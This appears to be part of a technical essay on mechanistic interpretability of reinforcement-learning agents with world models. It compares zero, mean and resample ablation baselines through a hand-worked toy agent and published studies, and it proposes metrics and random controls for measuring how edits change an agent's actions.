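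The restoration tests suggest examining *h* after ablating *z* in a Dreamer model, because without observations any lasting effect has to pass through *h*, whatever the baseline. A resampled code can leave the donor's door in *h*, while zeros or a mean code are inputs the update never received in training, so the resulting change in *h* may not represent any particular situation.

The experiments don't show which baseline's effect fades fastest, or whether zeros and means tend to drift into familiar but wrong states, as Berger and colleagues' findings might suggest. Answering either question would require running all three baselines on the same recipients, with shared noise and a random edit matched in size to each.

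### Real and imagined effects

An imagined rollout shows how the world model continues from an edit, which may differ from what would happen in the environment. Vakalis measured this kind of difference for actions rather than latent edits, running the same actions from the same real state in a simulator and in the model's imagination, then comparing their effects five steps later.

Before comparing them, Vakalis required a trained readout to pass two other tests. It had to recover the task variable from real states, and it had to detect the actions' real effect in the states the simulator reached. Otherwise, a poor readout could look like a poor prediction. The table gives the accuracy of the measured effects as R², where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting no effect, and a negative score is worse.

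| Model and task | Readout on the real outcome | Readout on the imagined outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, running cheetah | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, running cheetah | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWorldModel, spinning a hinged body | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

Both models learn to predict representations of images. The imagined effects were less accurate than the real ones in every trained model, but the gap varied greatly, even between three versions of LeWorldModel trained on the same task. LeWorldModel's readout on the cheetah task was weak, but that can't explain the model's strongly negative scores there, because the same readout scored above zero on real outcomes.

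Measuring only the overall similarity between latents would have missed the problem. In the cheetah task, the total change in LeWorldModel's features pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. But the part relevant to the task was almost at right angles to the real effect and too large by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. An edited rollout could therefore be close to a natural counterfactual in total latent distance and still be wrong about the variable under study.

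A small error in predicted reward doesn't guarantee good planning either. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2 on the cheetah task and found similarly small reward errors in all five. The largest model was one of the best at predicting reward but the worst at predicting how the task variables would change, and its performance collapsed when it planned.

Vakalis didn't test how well DreamerV3 predicts the effects of actions, so the size of the gap for Dreamer is unknown. Sharing noise doesn't remove the gap, because a model can respond to a change in the same wrong way every time. If a zeroed *h* leads to an imagined collision ten steps later, that is evidence of what the world model predicts from that latent. Showing that the edit would make the agent crash requires running the edited agent in the environment.

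## Drawing conclusions about the agent's choices

Suppose an agent stands at a junction and remembers which side a reward is on. One number in its recurrent state, *m*, is 2 if the reward is on the left and 4 if it is on the right. This agent is an invented illustration, simple enough to work out by hand. Its actor scores three actions,

$$
\text{left: } 3-m \qquad\quad \text{right: } m-3 \qquad\quad \text{look again: } 2-6\,|m-3|
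$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Both memories are equally common in the reference set, so the mean is 3, and a random donor supplies either a 2 or a 4.

| Memory | Left | Right | Look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, *m* = 2 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| Untouched, *m* = 4 | 0.118 | 0.876 | 0.006 |
| Zero | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Mean (3) | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.787 |
| Resampled, average over donors | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.006 |

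When *m* is 2, the untouched agent usually goes left. A researcher who asks why will get a different explanation from each baseline:

- After zero ablation, the agent goes left even more reliably. The memory looks unnecessary, and the agent seems to go left out of habit.
- After mean ablation, the agent usually looks again. The memory seems to save it a second look, and the agent seems to check when it doesn't know.
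- After resample ablation, the agent goes left or right equally often and almost never looks again. The memory seems to pick the side, and the agent seems to guess without it.

When *m* is 4, the agent usually goes right without ablation. Mean and resample ablation give the same probabilities as before and suggest the same explanations. Zero ablation now reverses the choice, so the memory looks decisive, although it looked unnecessary before. Someone who combined the two zero-ablation results might conclude that the agent goes left by default and uses its memory only to go right.

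That conclusion is wrong, because the scores treat left and right symmetrically. The agent appears to have a default because both memories share an offset of 3, which zero ablation removes along with the difference between the sides. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates these two effects and treats a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the component "under complete removal". If the left-right agent stored the sides as −1 and 1 and its scores were adjusted to match, it would behave identically, but zero and mean ablation would be the same edit.

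The explanation from mean ablation might be right. Suppose *m* starts each episode at 3 and moves to 2 or 4 once the agent has seen the reward. Then 3 means "not seen yet", and looking again is what this agent does without the information. But if *m* is never near 3 in natural states, training never shaped the actor's response there, and the second look is an accident. The table isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but we can do so with recordings of *m* from before the agent has seen the reward.

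Resampling correctly shows that the memory determines which side the agent chooses. With a donor value of 2, the agent goes left with probability 0.876, just as it would if it had seen the reward there. The even split between left and right comes from averaging over spoofed memories, so it doesn't mean that the agent guesses in any single run.

### The same edits a few steps later

The disagreement changes once the recurrent update acts on the edited value. Suppose that, without new information about the reward, the update is

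$$
m' = 3 + \tanh\bigl(3(m-3)\bigr)
$$

The memory update leaves natural memories almost unchanged (2 becomes 2.005 and 4 becomes 3.995), but it turns zero into almost exactly 2. One step after zero ablation, the agent therefore has an ordinary memory of a reward on the left. If the reward is on the left, the edit seems to have faded, but if it is on the right, the agent has a false memory that later updates preserve.

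The mean is unstable because the update maps 3 to itself but roughly triples any small deviation. A value of 3.01 becomes 3.03, 3.09, 3.26, 3.66 and then 3.96, so after five steps the agent has a memory of a reward on the right. If the reference set has 52 left episodes and 48 right ones, the mean is 2.96, which falls to 2.02 in four steps. The agent would probably look again at first and then head left, only because of that small imbalance in the reference set.

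A resampled memory continues to indicate the donor's side. After a few steps, zero, mean and resample ablation may therefore all leave the agent with a normal-looking memory, and they differ only in which side it indicates.

### A comparison of three baselines in IRIS

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, compared similar baselines in IRIS, a transformer world model that predicts tokens. It was trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong, with a 4 × 4 grid of tokens per image and a codebook of 512 entries. Zhang replaced one token at a time with zeros, a mean or a random codebook entry, then measured the change in the prediction by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

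In Breakout, the 16 positions ranked in nearly the same order under all three baselines. The rank correlation was 0.93 between zeros and means and above 0.99 between zeros and random entries. The position covering the score and part of the bricks came first under all three, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens.

This is good evidence that a rough map of which tokens matter can stay much the same when the baseline changes, but explanations of an action may still differ. Suppose the left-right agent also had 15 units that its actor ignored. All three baselines would rank *m* first and still give the three conflicting explanations above. A rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, and the divergence measures their size but not which outcome became more likely.

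IRIS also differs from a recurrent agent. After Zhang replaced one token, the transformer still had the other 15, whereas overwriting *h* in Dreamer removes the agent's memory. A random codebook entry also isn't quite a resampled value, because it may never occur at that position in a real image. Most importantly, Zhang measured only next-token predictions, not actions, returns or later steps.

Even rankings don't always carry over between baselines. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested methods for finding the important parts of language models. Some gradient-based methods that did well when judged by interchange interventions did much worse under zero ablation.

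Predictions of an agent's choices can also be a poor substitute for the choices themselves. In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, Xie (2026) simulated players who repeatedly chose among four options with drifting payoffs. Xie wrote the players' decision rule, so the correct response to an ablation was known. Several networks learned to predict the players' choices. Xie then replaced each player's past rewards with another player's and left the past choices unchanged.

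For players whose rule depended on rewards alone, the swap raised the true rule's prediction error by 2.067 nats. The error rose by only 0.458 for a recurrent network, 0.194 for a fine-tuned Llama model and 0.084 for a transformer. Before the swap, the Llama model predicted the choices almost as well as the true rule, with an error of 0.392 compared with 0.356. Past choices reveal a lot about a player's next choice, so a network can predict well while relying on rewards less than the player does.

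A small effect on a model that predicts an agent, or on a world model's imagined future, is weak evidence about the agent itself. To explain why the agent turned left, the experimenter has to measure the ablation's effect on the agent's action.

### Ablations that measured an agent's actions

No published study appears to compare how zero, mean and resample ablation affect the actions of an agent with a recurrent world model. The closest evidence comes from agents trained without a world model.

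*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer seemed to track the cheese, so the researchers resampled those channels' activations from other mazes.

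At the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split, resampling from donors with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% for donors with the cheese in the same place. The same-place donors serve as a control because they preserve the cheese's location but replace everything else the channels carry. Their result suggests that most, but not all, of the 40% comes from the cheese's location.

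A broader measure gave a weaker result. Mini and colleagues also averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Resampled channels | Donor with cheese in the same place | Donor with cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Donors with the cheese in the same place caused 70% as much change as random donors, so most of this average effect doesn't depend on the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues acknowledged that the result was somewhat weaker than their hypothesis implied. Most squares don't require a choice between the cheese and the corner, so averaging over them probably dilutes the effect. An experimenter should decide in advance which decisions the component ought to influence and report the effect on those decisions separately.

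The maze can also be run without cheese, which gives a natural comparison that many ablations lack. Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese. This often changed behaviour in the same way as removing the cheese, but not in every maze. Adding the difference had no effect on cheese-seeking, so an experiment that only added it would have missed the effect of subtracting it.

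In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used two baselines, each on a different part of a recurrent agent. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. It has no separate world model, but its hidden state stores planned moves in what the researchers call path channels.

For these channels, the researchers set the previous value to zero and let the network recompute the current one. This removes the stored plan while keeping the new value closer to values that occurred in training. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Doing it to a random set of 37 path channels reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

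One study used mean ablation to compare whole components of the agent's network. Replacing the cell state, a second memory inside the network, with its average over many boards reduced the solve rate by 21.28%. Doing the same to the hidden state reduced it by 100%. The solve rate alone can't show whether the agent failed every puzzle because it had lost its plan or because the averaged hidden state produced nonsense in later layers.

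Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a chosen alternative action. This worked in 99.7% of cases for channels that hold the next action, but in only 53.2% for channels that hold the agent's path. They attribute the lower figure to the choice of test cases, because the path channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. As in the maze, the measured effect of a component can depend on which decisions the experimenter includes.

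A poorly matched donor can also make a working edit look like a failure. In *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, the blogger orikabeli tried to move a simulated arm by copying activations between images in LeWorldModel. The edit seemed not to work until the donor and recipient images showed the nearby block at the same angle. The arm's measured position then shifted 5.49 times as much as the other measured properties. The experiment tested what the encoder represented and did not test an agent's behavior.

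### What to report about an action

These cases suggest reporting five things for each ablation:

1. the full action probabilities before and after the edit
2. how far the edit moved the agent towards the donor's action
3. the return that the edited agent earned in the real environment
4. the effect of random edits of equal size
5. all of the above under at least two baselines

The change in the full action probabilities can be summarised by

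$$
D = \tfrac12 \sum_a \bigl|\pi_{\text{edited}}(a) - \pi_{\text{untouched}}(a)\bigr|
$$

which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the agent switches completely to actions it never took before. Recording only the most likely action is less informative. A drop from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as no change, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 can count as a complete one.

*D* should be computed for each recipient-donor pair before averaging. Across both memories, the untouched left-right agent goes left 49.7% of the time, right 49.7% of the time, and looks again 0.6% of the time. The resampled agent has exactly the same overall frequencies. Comparing only these frequencies would suggest that resampling the memory did nothing, although it reverses half of the agent's usual choices. Xie uses a similar sum over actions to compare an ablated predictor with a known rule, also to keep opposite errors from cancelling.

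The second quantity shows the direction of the change. If *a*\* is the donor's most likely action,

$$
S = \frac{\pi_{\text{edited}}(a^*) - \pi_{\text{untouched}}(a^*)}{\pi_{\text{donor}}(a^*) - \pi_{\text{untouched}}(a^*)}
$$

A score of 0 means the edit didn't make the donor's action more likely, and 1 means the edit made it as likely as in the donor's own situation. The score is useful only when the donor and recipient prefer different actions, because otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

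WorldModelLens (Challagundla et al.) uses a formula of this form for patching but clamps the result between 0 and 1. The unclamped score is better for ablations. When *m* is 4, zero ablation moves the agent towards "left" with a score of 1.16, which indicates that the edit pushed the agent further than any natural left memory would. Clamping reduces the score to 1, which makes the edit look like a perfect copy of the left memory.

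The third quantity requires running the edited agent in its environment. For the left-right agent, suppose the reward is 1, and a second look restores the memory but subtracts 0.1 from the total. The untouched agent then earns 0.88 on average. The table shows all three measures when the experimenter edits *m* once. Here *S* measures movement towards the action of a donor from the opposite side.

| Baseline | *D*, from *m* = 2 | *D*, from *m* = 4 | *S*, from *m* = 2 | *S*, from *m* = 4 | Average return |
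|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.15 | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.78 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.72 |
| Resample | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Zero and resample ablation give the same return, although the agent nearly always goes left under zero ablation and goes to whichever side its donor indicates under resample ablation. The return alone therefore can't explain the agent's choice. *D* and *S* together separate the cases better. Under mean ablation, *D* is large and *S* is near zero, which shows that the agent switched to a third action.

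Conversely, a study that reports only how often the action changes leaves out how much those changes affect performance. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go agent that assigns each position to one of several learned concepts before it moves. Overriding the concept changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 tests, but the effect on winning varied greatly between concepts. Replacing the moves from the most common concept, which covered 33.0% of positions, with random legal moves lowered the win rate by 9.4 points. Doing the same for a concept that covered 15.4% of positions lowered it by 48.2 points.

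### Random edits of equal size

A change in the agent's behaviour might come from disturbing the latent at all, rather than from losing the information that the edit removed. Random edits can be used to estimate how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, added learned vectors to a Sokoban agent's memory to make it take the longer of two routes. They compared the results with those of random vectors of similar length:

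| Intended change | Layer | Learned vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent walks the long way | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors produced the intended route surprisingly often. For pushing a box, the learned vectors' success rate was 25 percentage points higher than the random vectors' in layer 1 and 77 points higher in layer 3. This difference between layers is much larger than the learned vectors' success rates alone suggest.

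One random edit isn't enough to estimate the average success rate under random edits. In the layer 3 walking test, the standard deviation of the success rate across random vectors was 37.9 points. Bush and colleagues tested five vectors, which gives a standard error of about 17 points for the mean. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 58 random vectors.

"Equal size" also needs a definition, because two ablations can remove the same number of directions but different amounts of signal energy. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) removes directions that encode speed from the visual input to a language model, which lowers accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of speeds from 98.9% to 65.7%. Removing 24 random directions leaves accuracy at 99.1%. A second set of 24 random directions is a more convincing control because it was chosen to remove as much energy as the speed directions, almost seven times as much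 as the first set. Removing it leaves accuracy at 97.2%.

For *h* in a Dreamer agent, a random direction with the same length as the real edit is usually too weak a control, because many directions in a large latent don't affect the actor's output. A better control is the difference between two random natural states, rescaled to that length. For *z*, the equivalent control changes the same number of categorical variables as the real edit, setting each to a random option. Zero and mean ablations of *z* have no exact random control, because neither produces a valid code.

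Yao and colleagues also tested whether the size of an edit matters by rescaling their reference patch to the length of each learned edit while keeping its direction. This complements the random-direction control, which tests whether direction matters at a given size. Size mattered in an earlier study of a Sokoban agent, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), where large edits sometimes caused random actions and small ones sometimes had no effect.

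The ratio of a targeted edit's effect to that of random controls also depends on the test data. In 2026, *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* reported that ablating the directions that represent motion in a video encoder had 43 times the effect of ablating random directions on synthetic clips, and 5.3 times the effect on real video. Both figures support the claim that the encoder uses the motion directions, but the study didn't involve an agent, so it doesn't show how much those directions would influence an action.

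### When two baselines disagree

When baselines agree, they support only the claim they agree on. In the left-right agent, all three baselines change the action probabilities on average, so they all support the claim that the memory affects the choice. Only mean ablation supports the claim that the agent looks again when it has no memory, and only zero ablation supports the claim that it goes left by default.

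A narrower description, such as "When we replaced *m* with its mean, the agent looked again in 79% of decisions", avoids this problem because it remains true whatever the other baselines show. The claim that the agent looks again when it is unsure requires further evidence, such as the agent looking again in natural episodes before it has seen the reward.

It is also best to choose the baselines, decisions and predicted actions before running the experiment. Otherwise, a researcher with three conflicting results can report only the one that fits. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, for example, registered its pass criteria before testing newly trained models.

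Xie's experiment suggests another way to check the baselines. An experimenter could attach a simple, hand-written actor to a real agent's latent, for example one that turns left whenever a particular variable of *z* indicates a door. Because the correct explanation of this actor's choices is known, the experimenter can see which baselines recover it. A baseline that fails this test would be hard to defend. Passing doesn't guarantee that it works for the trained actor, which may respond differently to unusual latents.

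### Why planning agents are more exposed

In a Dreamer agent, a bad baseline affects the current action only through the actor. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark that disturbs the camera images of such agents, points out that a disturbance can also reach the recurrent state, the value estimates and the imagined futures. For planners such as PlaNet and TD-MPC2, the imagined futures matter most because these agents use them to choose every action.

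The more plans a planner compares, the more an edit can mislead it. Suppose 100 candidate plans are equally good, but the edit adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each predicted return. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which is too high by about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 candidates, it is too high by about 3.2. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't affect the choice, because it doesn't change how the plans rank.

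*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) explains why that order can be fragile even without an edit. Ordinary training tests a model's prediction for the recorded action, while planning compares the predicted consequences of different actions. A model can predict well by assuming that visible motion will continue, even if its predictions depend only weakly on the action. Different plans may then have similar predicted returns, so a small error can change which plan ranks first.

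The left-right example shows how this could change an explanation. Suppose a planner that imagines at least five steps ahead replaces the actor. It predicts a reward of 1 if the plan ends on the side that *m* indicates at that point, and it subtracts 0.1 for a second look. After zero ablation, *m* becomes 2 in the first imagined step, so the planner always goes left and predicts the full reward.

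After mean ablation, the result depends on tiny differences between the plans. If imagining a move to the left puts *m* slightly below 3, and imagining a move to the right puts it slightly above, the update amplifies each small deviation into a full memory. Both plans then predict a reward of 1, so looking again would only lower the predicted reward by 0.1. The planner never looks again, whereas the actor usually did after the same edit.

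Comparing the predicted return with the actual return helps to detect this. In the example, the planner predicts a return of 1 after mean ablation but earns only 0.5 on average. If the latent had represented the lost information as unknown, the planner would have looked again and predicted 0.9. A large gap shows that the planner is acting on false predictions, but not whether they came from an unnatural latent or from a natural one that describes the wrong situation, such as a resampled memory.

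Measuring action probabilities also requires a different method for planners. PlaNet samples its candidate plans, so two searches from the same latent can end in different actions. The experimenter has to run the search many times from both the edited and the unedited latent and compare how often each action is chosen. For TD-MPC2, every search should start from the same previous plan.

In TD-MPC2, an experimenter can directly test how much planning adds to the effect of an edit by giving the same edited latent to the small policy network alone and to the full planner. If the planner's choice changes much more than the policy network's, and random edits of equal size don't produce the same difference, the extra change probably comes from how the dynamics, reward and value networks respond to the baseline.
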